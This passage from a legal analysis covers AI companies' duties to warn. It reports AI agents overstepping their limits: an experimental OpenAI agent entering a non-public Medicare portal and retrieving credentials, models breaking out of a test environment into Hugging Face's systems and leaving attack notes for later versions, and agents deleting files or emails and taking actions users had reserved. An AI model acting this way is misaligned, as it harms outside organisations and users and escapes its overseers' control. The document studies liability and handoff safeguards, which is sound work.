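Privacy is one reason to hesitate. In *Tarasoff*, a dissenting judge warned that patients would stop confiding in therapists, and that more of them might become violent as a result. Chatbot users might react the same way. The federal Stored Communications Act, which OpenAI cited when it tried to keep Van Rootselaar's chats sealed, is also an obstacle. It lets the providers it covers give messages to the government in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but has no matching exception for telling the intended victim. A duty to tell the police would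 therefore be easier to comply with than a duty to tell Doe.

False alarms are a bigger problem because of the scale. Imagine a chatbot with 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. An automated filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would flag 950 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. If staff then reviewed every flag and cleared 99% of the harmless users, around 1,000 innocent people would still be on the list, and armed police could visit some of them because they were writing a crime novel.

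*Tarasoff*'s "should have concluded" test is hard to apply to AI companies. A therapist has met the patient and has professional standards for judging danger, but AI companies have no settled equivalent. A duty based only on what the company actually knew would be clearer, but it would give companies a reason not to look for signs of danger.

It seems defensible to impose a narrow duty on companies to take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person once staff have reviewed a credible threat against that person. Doe has a better case under this rule than most of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs because she gave OpenAI her own name as well as the stalker's. The argument about false alarms is also weaker in her case because OpenAI could compare its own flag with her report.

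### Rulings in the second half of 2026

No American court appears to have decided between July and early December 2026 whether an AI company wrongly failed to warn someone. The motions in the Tumbler Ridge cases are undecided. OpenAI has made a similar argument in a Florida suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, described in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In California state court, a judge is coordinating twelve cases about psychological harm to ChatGPT users, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

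Courts decided some related questions in these months. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July a judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue Google over false statements by its AI. His claim concerns what the AI said, not a missing warning. In August a federal appeals court held that under hacking law a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing", which may matter in suits over agents that enter other companies' systems. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, Judge Jacqueline Corley ruled that most of Van Rootselaar's chats could become public. That ruling doesn't settle what duty OpenAI had, but it gives both sides evidence about what the company could have known.

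### Negligence or product liability?

Scholars disagree about which branch of tort law should govern these cases. Sharkey favors product liability because a court can examine the product itself instead of the developer's often opaque practices. She expects lawsuits to reveal information about risks. Drug makers, for example, keep studying their drugs after approval partly because patients can sue over missing warnings. She also stresses that a seller's duties continue after the sale, so M could not test its model once and then ignore reports of new errors.

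Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to product liability because foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most AI products, do so many different jobs that he wants a flexible standard. He also thinks negligence better accounts for benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. Negligence can also cover activities that product liability may not, such as a company's internal use of its own model.

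The usual objection to negligence as a basis for liability is that an outsider can't show what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan answers it with a malfunction rule from product law. If a model does something much like a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. A patient who got a thousand times the right dose would not have to explain which step in M's training went wrong.

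The rule would help the patient less in the case of the blank field on A's order form, because both agents worked as specified. Even if an agent clearly malfunctioned, the patient would have to show whose agent it was, which is easy with one chatbot but much harder with five agents and no record of the handoffs.

Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to some emotional and financial injuries, but only when the model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. This could help Doe, whose injuries are largely emotional. It would probably not help a company that paid a fraudster because a handoff left out a line, since such an omission is an ordinary lapse.

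Sharkey and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether liability produces information or suppresses it. *Garcia* partly supports both. The lawsuit drew attention to Google's internal research, as Sharkey would hope, but that research became a reason to find a duty, as Ramakrishnan fears. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect company lawyers to push for less candor about risks. Sharkey and Ramakrishnan both want regulation before release as well as lawsuits.

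For M's dose-unit error, the choice between negligence and product liability matters less than the debate suggests, because the two kinds of failure-to-warn claim are so similar in practice. Negligence fits the kidney-test note better, because the court does not first have to decide whether a handoff is a product. A sensible lawyer would plead both, as Doe's lawyer did.

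## OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal: telling outsiders about a danger found late

In September 2026 OpenAI told Services Australia that one of OpenAI's AI agents had entered its computers in June. Services Australia is the government agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It had not bought the agent or agreed to work with it, and had not noticed that the agent had entered its computers.

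The case applies to chains only by analogy, because this agent was not cooperating with another party's agent. But as in the refill example, one company's software affected another organisation, and only the first company had the record.

Much of the record is public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the government's correspondence. On 23 November, the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) contains a timeline based on them, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) gives the date of the report to the cyber security centre.

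### Who knew what, and when

| Australian Eastern time, 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal. |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has a written record of the incident. |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public. |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox. |
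| 14 September | Staff begin checking the report, and their chief gives other technology executives a heads-up. |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre hears of it. |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public. |

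It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in, so some accounts give that date. OpenAI sent its email 83 days later. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the breach for the first 54 of those days, but its security team knew for the remaining 29.

OpenAI may have spent some of those 29 days checking. It was looking back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had to work out which organisations its agents had affected. But it could have sent a two-line notice in August and the details later.

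Albanese objected to the inbox as well as the delay. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, quotes him calling the manner of the notification "unacceptable". The inbox is meant for reports of security flaws, and outside researchers routinely use inboxes like it. But those researchers are usually reporting a flaw they noticed, whereas OpenAI's own agent had used this flaw. The email described a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff spent days confirming it before the news reached anyone more senior. Sterling Drug's product card had a similar weakness, since the people who needed its information could easily miss how important it was.

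On 6 October, when its chief strategy officer Jason Kwon appeared before Australian lawmakers, OpenAI conceded that it had botched the response, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

### What the agent accessed

OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spends per head on skin medicines in communities across the state of Victoria. The model was experimental, for internal use only, and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. When it had trouble finding the figures, it went into parts of the portal that were not public. Both sides say there is no evidence that it saw anyone's medical records.

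Albanese and OpenAI at first gave different accounts of what else the agent had done. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) compared the two accounts on 24 September. Albanese said that the agent had written files to an internal server, while OpenAI's published account mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names. Yet OpenAI had told the agency about a small test file in a private email two weeks earlier. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of that statement, which confirms that the agent ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics.

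The credentials are the most worrying item. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials. Eighteen days later it reported that the agent had retrieved some. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but anyone at the agency who believed the email had less reason to change passwords immediately. Because a mistaken reassurance can be worse than saying nothing, a warning like this should list what the sender has not finished checking.

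The same review found activity on three other Australian sites, those of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At the institute, agents tried and failed to bypass access controls, and what they downloaded appears to have been public. There is probably no legal duty to report a failed attempt that harmed nobody, but the institute would likely still want to know, if only to check whether someone else had tried the same thing and succeeded.

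### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI started that review because of an incident in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) dates the breakout to between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face found the intrusion first, and on 16 July it published a post about an attack by an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI reportedly didn't know what its models had done until it saw the post. The two companies made official contact around 20 July, and OpenAI confirmed its role on 21 July.

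Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, so it could describe the attack in detail. But it did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI had that information but did not realise it.

Hugging Face could protect itself before OpenAI told it anything, but Services Australia could not, because it had not detected the intrusion. A legal duty to tell outsiders would matter most to organisations that have not detected the danger themselves. The pharmacy in the refill example is one of these, because nothing in the order it received would make it suspect that a line was missing.

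### Does a company know what its agent recorded?

A duty to warn usually depends on what a company knew or should have known. Under a rule called imputation, section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats an employer as knowing whatever its human employees know, if the fact is material to their jobs. If a nurse at Company A learned that a patient's kidney test was outstanding, the law would treat A as knowing it too, even if the nurse told nobody. Without the rule, a company could avoid knowledge by keeping bad news from its managers.

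If imputation applied to software, OpenAI would be treated as knowing about the Medicare breach on 19 June. The rule has an exception for an employee who acts against the employer for purely private ends, but it would probably not help OpenAI because, by its own account, the agent was still trying to find the information OpenAI had asked for.

The obstacle is that software is not an agent in the legal sense. The same Restatement calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a thermometer in A's medicine fridge recorded that the fridge got too warm overnight, nobody would say that A knew this before someone read the thermometer.

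A Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), shows how a court might handle a program that acts on its own. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading software sold coins at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's defense depended partly on whether B2C2 had known that the other side was trading by mistake. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known from writing the software until the trades took place, and found that he had not known of any such mistake. The one dissenting judge would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing those prices.

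B2C2's software always gave the same output for the same input, so its programmer could have worked out in advance what it would do. Nobody at OpenAI could have done that with the Medicare agent. If a court looked only at what the engineers knew, it would find that OpenAI knew nothing until August, and the less predictable an agent was, the less its owner would be treated as knowing. The dissenting judge's approach suits AI agents better because the court would consider what a person would have concluded from the facts the software had.

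Courts can reach a similar result without treating software as a person, by asking what the company should have learned from its own logs. The answer depends on how closely a careful company would have watched.

| When OpenAI knew or should have known | Argument | Days until the email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent's knowledge counts as OpenAI's, or live monitoring should have caught the breach | 83 |
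| 21 July | The Hugging Face breach gave OpenAI a reason to search its older logs | 51 |
| 12 August | Staff had recorded the incident | 29 |

The June date is hard to defend because nobody can read billions of runs. If a company were treated as knowing the contents of all of them, it would be in breach of duties that none of its staff knew it had. But a company can watch riskier runs more closely. This agent had access to the live internet and lacked some of the usual safeguards, so OpenAI had good reason to set an alert for attempts to get into other people's systems. Coker quotes the security researcher Ax Sharma, who thinks companies that deploy agents should assume they will miss such behavior "without dedicated runtime monitoring". The July date is the easiest to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that its models could enter a stranger's systems unnoticed. It would still have needed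 some time to search, so a court might choose a date in late July or early August.

Another detail from July makes it harder to argue that a company doesn't know what is in its agents' records until a person reads them. ITPro cites a Reuters report that one OpenAI agent had left notes about its attack for future versions to use. If that is right, OpenAI's software could have acted on information that, legally, OpenAI did not yet have. Company A would be in the same position with the kidney-test note. A's agent can use the note to withhold a refill, and A benefits from the safer service. It would be unfair to let A rely on the note to withhold refills and then deny knowing about it when the pharmacy releases the drug.

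### The post-sale duty to warn

Even if OpenAI knew by 12 August, that knowledge alone would not have legally obliged it to tell Services Australia. One possible basis for an obligation is a seller's duty to warn about a danger it discovers only after the sale.

An early example is *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), from the Michigan Supreme Court. General Motors learned that the power brakes on some 1953 Buicks could fail. It told dealers to repair the cars when they came in, but it didn't tell the owners. At one dealership, a mechanic forgot that a car's brakes weren't working and drove it into a colleague, Comstock, who lost a leg. The court held that a manufacturer must give prompt warning if it learns of a life-threatening defect shortly after putting a product on the market.

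Section 10 of the 1998 Restatement on products liability sets out four conditions for this duty. By 12 August, OpenAI's position was roughly as follows:

1. **The product creates a substantial risk to people or property, and the seller knows about it or ought to.** OpenAI knew what its agent had done. The risk is debatable, since the portal held statistics, but stolen credentials can sometimes open other systems.
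2. **The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.** OpenAI knew whose portal it was, and nothing suggested that the agency had noticed.
3. **A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.** Services Australia has a security operations center that works around the clock. Its staff were already fixing the system three days after they found the email.
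4. **The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.** An email or a phone call costs almost nothing, so even a modest risk would be enough.

Services Australia would do fairly well on these conditions, but a court would probably never reach them, because section 10 applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, and OpenAI had kept this experimental model to itself. The agency need not have been a customer, since Comstock hadn't bought the Buick either, but the Buick had been sold to someone. A company might therefore owe less under section 10 for an unfinished agent that it runs privately than for a finished one that it sells, although the unfinished agent may well be more dangerous.

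The section also covers only harm to people or property. If the delay had only wasted the agency's staff time, that would usually count as financial loss. The agency might argue that altered files are damaged property, but a small test file would be weak evidence of that.

Section 10 works much better for the model provider, M. Suppose M discovers the dose-unit error in March, two months after A built its refill agent. M has sold a product, knows who its customers are and can email them that day. It probably can't identify the patients, so its duty under this section would normally be to tell A.

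### The duty to deal with a risk one has created

Section 321 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts applies when someone does something and later realises, or should realise, that it has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm to another person. They must then take reasonable care to prevent the harm, even if they had no reason to expect danger when they acted. The duty doesn't require a sale. A golfer who hits a ball toward an empty green, then sees someone walk out of a bunker into its path, has to shout a warning.

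Section 321 seems closer to the facts, because OpenAI ran an agent and later learned that the agent had entered a stranger's server. The section doesn't require a special relationship like the one in *Tarasoff*, so the objection that Services Australia was a stranger doesn't apply.

It's less clear which risk OpenAI had created. The portal's weakness was there before the agent arrived, and a passer-by who noticed it would normally have no duty to report it. But OpenAI did create some new risks. Its agent had left files on the server and retrieved credentials, and if OpenAI's logs still contained those credentials, anyone who got into the logs could have used them.

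Section 321's limit to physical harm is a bigger problem, because an outsider reading aggregate statistics about skin medicines doesn't physically hurt anyone. Section 39 of the Third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm, which updates the rule, has the same limit. If the agent had instead changed a setting in a hospital's infusion pump system, section 321 would fit well, and waiting 29 days to tell the hospital would be very hard to defend.

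The section also fits the refill example. Suppose A checks its logs on Tuesday and finds that Monday's order went to the pharmacy without the kidney-test note. The patient will collect the drug on Wednesday. A has created a risk of physical harm and now knows about it, so it should call the pharmacy. The patient's lawyers would not have to prove that A was careless on Monday or that its agent is a product.

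### What Australian law required

No Australian statute seems to have required OpenAI to send its email. Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold, and its critical infrastructure law requires operators of important systems to report cyber incidents. If either law had applied to the Medicare portal, the duty to report would have fallen on Services Australia, as the organisation that suffered the breach, and it could not have reported the incident without knowing about it.

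The government's response also suggests that there was a gap. It ordered a review, and the prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* includes a chapter on reporting obligations. The third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. It also plans an AI safety regulator to enforce standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

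The review also covers options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to data requires proof that someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which is difficult when only software was involved. Australia already has a failure-to-prevent offence for foreign bribery, which makes a company liable for an associate's bribe unless the company had adequate procedures to stop it. A similar offence for AI agents would remove the need to prove what the company knew, but it would punish the break-in and wouldn't by itself make anyone report it sooner.

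Australian negligence law may offer more than the American rules, because it is somewhat more willing to compensate financial loss. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company supplied diseased seed potatoes to a farm in South Australia. Western Australia banned potatoes grown within 20 kilometers of an outbreak, so the Perres, who farmed nearby, lost a valuable market although their crop was healthy. The High Court held that the supplier owed them a duty of care, partly because the supplier knew of the risk to growers like the Perres and they could do nothing to protect themselves.

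By analogy, there is a respectable argument that OpenAI had a duty to warn Services Australia, because OpenAI knew from August which agency its agent had affected, and the agency couldn't protect itself from a breach it hadn't noticed. No court appears to have tested this argument on an AI incident. Services Australia would still have to show what harm the delay caused. It would have had to investigate and repair the portal even if OpenAI had called on 12 August, and there is no public evidence that anyone else used the weakness during the 29 days. If someone had, OpenAI could have pointed out that the agency took another day and a half to open the email.

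### The lawsuit over OpenAI's agents

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported on 30 September that OpenAI was being sued over attacks by its agents. There appears to have been no ruling by early December. Kovacs also reported a warning from Anthropic that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

A victim of such an attack can sue over the break-in itself, so it may not need to rely on a duty to warn. The delay in telling the victim could still affect damages, especially if it gave someone else time to use the same weakness.

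The lawyer Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises a difficulty for any negligence claim over the break-in. If agents sometimes harm outsiders even when companies take reasonable care, negligence law may leave those outsiders without compensation. This is much less of a problem for a claim about late notice, because OpenAI could certainly have given notice in August, even if it could not have stopped every agent from misbehaving in June.

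## Experiments on whether warnings survive agent handoffs

Services Australia heard nothing for weeks because OpenAI had not yet sent a warning. In the refill example, Company A's agent does send the pharmacy a message, but the message omits the kidney-test note. Several research groups measured this kind of loss in 2026. They typically gave an agent a restriction to pass on, then checked what reached the next agent and what that agent did.

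### Mentioning a condition without its force

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied invented office tasks in which an agent may not act until a requirement is met. In one task, an agent has to send a vendor a redacted summary before a deadline, but the security review hasn't approved it. A reviewing agent read the whole file and identified the problem. A separate model call then wrote a handoff, and another call chose an action after seeing the handoff and the task, but not the full policy. The main experiment had 1,296 episodes on six model configurations. The reviewer correctly identified the problem in every episode, so any failure came after the review.

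The researchers call the unmet condition a blocker and divide it into four parts. For the refill patient, these would be:

- the stop status (do not release the drug)
- the unmet condition (the kidney test is not back)
- the responsible person (the patient's doctor, who can lift the hold)
- the safe alternative (keep the order on hold and ask the doctor)

A handoff can mention the condition but make it seem less binding. In the vendor task, one handoff described the missing approval as a formality to complete afterwards. The last agent acknowledged that approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway. Searching that handoff for the word "approval" would not have revealed the problem.

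Sun and colleagues therefore counted how often the handoff weakened or lost the blocker and how often the last agent chose a forbidden action.

| Type of handoff | Blocker weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocker copied in full | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral: leaves the approval for a later agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Multihop compression: summarises the record over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
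| Repeated low-risk framing: keeps describing the task as safe | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation: puts a plan or deadline ahead of the blocker | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Compression that keeps a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |

Ownership deferral would be easy to miss in the refill chain. A's agent might write "pharmacy to confirm any outstanding checks" instead of "hold until the doctor has seen the kidney result". The first note sounds responsible, but it leaves out which check is outstanding and who can clear it.

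Multihop compression damaged more handoffs than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions, possibly because it kept the safe alternative more often. It dropped the stop status in 86.1% of handoffs but the safe alternative in only 54.2%, so in nearly half of them the last agent still had a harmless option.

### Repairing the handoff

To find out which parts of a blocker matter most, the researchers put them back into damaged handoffs, with 64 episodes for each version.

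| Part restored | Forbidden action |
| --- | --- |
| None | 81.2% |
| Unmet condition only | 73.4% |
| Responsible person only | 21.9% |
| Safe alternative only | 10.9% |
| Stop status only | 0% |
| All four | 0% |

Restoring only the unmet condition barely helped. This matters for the blank field on A's order form, where adding a "pending" option seemed the simplest fix. If B reads "kidney test pending" as background information, it may release the drug anyway. "Do not release: kidney test pending" would be safer. The stop status was enough to prevent forbidden actions in the experiment, but a real pharmacy also has to know when it can release the drug and whom to ask.

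These versions used newly written handoffs, which might have differed in other ways. For a tighter comparison, the researchers took 64 damaged handoffs and ran each through two executor setups, first unrepaired and then with all four parts restored. Without repairs, the last agent recognised the blocker 6.2% of the time and chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. With repairs, it recognised the blocker 99.2% of the time and never chose a forbidden action.

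They also left the handoffs damaged and told the last agent to check for authorization before acting. A mild version of this prompt cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, and stricter versions cut them to zero. But 95.3% of the handoffs were still defective, because the prompt changed only how the last agent responded to them.

Such a prompt can prevent an accident without fixing its cause. Suppose B asks the doctor to confirm every refill before releasing it. The patient is safe, and A's accident record looks perfect. If the pharmacy later drops the check to speed up orders, or forwards A's message to a delivery company whose agent has no such check, A's handoffs become dangerous even though A has changed nothing. A could have discovered the problem earlier only by reading the handoffs, because the outcomes had not revealed it.

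### Facts survive better than limits

A short handoff has to leave something out, so a warning may be lost simply for lack of space. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Facts Without Rules* by scoring facts and limits separately. They wrote 36 scenarios about work such as scheduling, human resources and medical administration. Each scenario included facts the next agent needed and limits on how it could use other information, such as an instruction to keep a lawyer's appointment out of the final note.

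These privacy limits are much like safety warnings. Both are short conditions that restrict what the next agent may do, and the agent can finish its job without them. For example, B can fill an order for 50 micrograms whether or not the order also includes an instruction to wait for a kidney test.

An AI judge gave each item 1 point if the handoff preserved it, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if omitted. The researchers then compared ordinary handoffs with handoffs of at most 25 words.

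| Model | Limits, ordinary handoff | Limits, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

The models cut the limits and kept almost all the facts. A flagship model did the same under the 25-word cap, scoring 0.526 for limits and 0.983 for facts.

Hedges such as "not confirmed" survived less well than limits on who could receive a fact. At 25 words, GPT-5-mini scored 0.482 for hedges and 0.806 for limits on recipients, while DeepSeek scored 0.375 and 0.815. Losing a hedge could be dangerous in medicine, because "probably 50 micrograms, not confirmed" might reach the pharmacy as a definite dose.

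The source conversations averaged only 29 words, far shorter than a patient's record. But the result also held on 493 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a dataset built by other researchers. In compressed summaries of those agent records, limits scored 0.28 and facts scored 0.95. Later agents are unlikely to restore a missing limit. When Wang and colleagues reviewed 40 handoffs written from material with no stated limit, only three added any caution about the sensitive fact.

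### Vague and explicit wording

The researchers next held the sensitive fact constant and changed only the wording of the limit. This table shows how many of 48 outputs leaked the fact.

| Wording | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| A request to consider not disclosing it | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| A statement that it is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
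| An order not to disclose it | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These counts include only exact phrases and known aliases. A detector that also covered paraphrases found more leaks overall, but the same sharp drop when the wording specified what the agent should not do.

The label on Raymond Gomez's flint was vague in the same way as "use discretion". A court deciding whether a warning to an agent was adequate could reasonably ask for wording the agent can act on, and "take care with kidney patients" would probably fail that test.

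Wang and colleagues also tried an allowlist, a data field listing who could receive each fact, which they filled in from the correct answers. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked nothing in 48 outputs each, and Qwen leaked four times. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the entries, leaks rose to 44, 38 and 35, about as many as with no limit. A misspelled field name produced between 14 and 23 leaks. A correctly formatted warning with the wrong value is therefore little better than no warning, and may be worse if it convinces people that somebody has checked. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Signed but Not Safe* that signed requirement lists have the same weakness, since a signature protects a list in transit but not from mistakes made when writing it.

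The allowlist was not clearly better than plain language. An explicit written limit allowed zero, one and one leaks in the same test.

Leaks occurred even when a single agent saw everything. In a control test, the researchers gave one agent the full conversation, including every limit, with no handoff. GPT-5-mini leaked in 20 of 48 outputs and DeepSeek in 11. When a handoff carried the sensitive fact with an explicit limit attached, GPT-5-mini leaked only twice and DeepSeek once. So A couldn't make the refill safe just by sending the pharmacy the patient's whole file, because B might not treat the kidney note in it as an instruction. Better models may have less trouble with this, as the flagship model leaked only once in 48 outputs when given the full conversation.

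### More agents and more layers

Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, varied how many agents shared the job of checking a bank's customers for problems such as hidden owners or matches with sanctions lists. In some versions, one agent did everything. In others, the work passed through a three-stage pipeline, or a coordinating agent (an orchestrator) assigned parts of it to subagents and received only their written reports.

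The results below include only facts that an agent had discovered. When more than one agent did the work, each of these facts had to cross two handoffs.

| Arrangement | Facts lost, Qwen2.5-32B | Facts lost, GPT-4.1-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 0 of 16 | 0 of 27 |
| Three-stage pipeline | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Orchestrator and subagents | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent's zeros are true by definition, because it has no handoff in which to lose anything. The difference between the two models is more informative. Qwen's orchestrator made 27 discoveries in 100 episodes, against 16 for the single agent, but then lost 22 of them.

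Losing information in handoffs made agents too lax in one task and too cautious in another. In the first, a handoff dropped the sign of a hidden owner, and nobody screened that person. In the second, a handoff dropped the evidence that a customer was not the politician with a similar name, so the bank's agent escalated an innocent person's case. Similarly, if a handoff in the refill chain left out "kidney test back, result normal", the pharmacy might withhold medicine that the patient needs. Telling every agent to stop when in doubt can therefore cause harm too.

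Li and Wang observe that "the component that violates is not the component that failed". This gives a jury dividing fault between A and the pharmacy a reason to look beyond the company whose agent released the drug. The study is weak evidence about good systems, though, because only eight of its 596 episodes met all of its standards for success.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 600 office tasks where the user had reserved certain actions for their own approval. Nobody attacked or tried to trick the system. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. The rate was 2.7% with one layer of supervising agents and 19.8% with three. The deeper systems also had more agents and more handoffs, so depth may not be the only cause. Networks of equal agents stayed below 1% but finished fewer tasks.

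Unauthorised actions occurred in 12.5% of tasks when a strong lead agent had weaker agents under it, compared with 0.6% when every agent used the strong model. In a chain of companies, A might test its agent with copies of its own model and never learn that the pharmacy uses a cheaper one.

Xu and colleagues then compared two defenses. One checked every pending action against the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations and lowered the task completion rate by 1.6 percentage points. The other passed a list of permissions from agent to agent, and it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the job required. These results are some of the best evidence for letting the last agent consult the source directly instead of relying on a chain of messages.

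Similar failures have happened outside the laboratory. Xu and colleagues recount that in July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. An agent can lose an instruction even without handing work to another agent. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a test, prompted by a reported incident, in which a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until instructed. The agent obeyed until the system condensed its conversation history into a summary that left out the instruction. It then deleted ten emails.

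### How often this happens

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) give a much less alarming figure. They sorted the failures in 1,642 records of multi-agent systems at work and traced only 0.85% of those failures to information withholding, where an agent did not share important information it had. Another 1.9% came from agents ignoring what others had told them, and 2.8% from lost conversation history. Together, these make up about one failure in 18.

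That figure is compatible with the 76.7% for ownership deferral because the studies covered different tasks. Cemri and colleagues looked at all failures, including many in tasks with no warning to lose, while Sun and colleagues used only tasks that had a blocker and chose handoff styles likely to damage the warning about it. Their 76.7% therefore indicates how harmful ownership deferral is when it happens, but not how often ordinary agents do it. Failure counts can also miss damaged handoffs that happened to end safely.

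The design of Sun's experiment may also have raised the rate of forbidden actions. The last agent was instructed to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop merely because of caveats. The tasks had fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions, whereas a real pharmacist could telephone the doctor.

Most of the tests also used models well behind the best ones available in December 2026, and the choice of model made a large difference. In a smaller set of 68 episodes per model, GLM-4.5-Air weakened or lost the blocker 64.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning did so 2.9% of the time. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4's rate rose to 17.6%.

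*Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) suggests that strong models can avoid the problem when their job is to pass a message on accurately. The strong models it tested showed no loss over several handoffs, but the weak ones showed some. However, *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports losses for all six models it tested when an agent had to pass on rules it had worked out itself. A written hold should be easier to preserve than a danger that A's agent inferred from scattered test results, because the agent only has to copy the hold.

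### The cost of four handoffs

Small losses can add up over a chain. Suppose a hold has to travel from A's agent through three intermediaries to the pharmacy's agent, which makes four handoffs. If each one keeps the warning with a probability of 0.9, the chance that it arrives is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561, or about 65.6%

The other 34.39% of warnings are lost. Suppose ten refills a month are dangerous without the hold, and each lost warning leads to an injury costing $200,000. The expected loss is 10 × 0.3439 × $200,000 = $687,800 a month. If A sent holds directly to the pharmacy through a channel that was 98% reliable, the expected loss would be 10 × 0.02 × $200,000 = $40,000 a month.

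| Route for the warning | Chance of arriving | Expected monthly loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four handoffs | 65.6% | $687,800 |
| Direct channel | 98% | $40,000 |
| Both, if they fail independently | 99.3% | $13,756 |

To match the direct channel, each of the four handoffs would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

The 0.9 is illustrative and was not measured in a real chain. It is higher than the survival rate in most of Sun's handoffs and lower than GPT-4.1-mini's in the bank tests. The calculation also assumes that the handoffs fail independently, which may be wrong if all the agents use M's model, because they might drop the same kinds of warning. In the extreme case, any warning that survived the first handoff would survive the rest, so 90% would arrive and the expected loss would fall to $200,000.

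But one failure can also make another more likely. A softened warning may be easier for the next agent to drop, which would push the arrival rate below 65.6%. A company also can't count on a later agent to fix the warning. *Faithful, Not Corrective* reports that an error planted in a message passed between weak models survived in 83% to 100% of chains.

The other assumption is that the pharmacy obeys every warning it receives. If it obeyed only 90% of them, the expected loss would be $819,020 through the chain and $236,000 through the direct channel. The direct channel would still save $583,020 a month, but the pharmacy would have a much bigger problem to fix.

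### What the figures would mean in court

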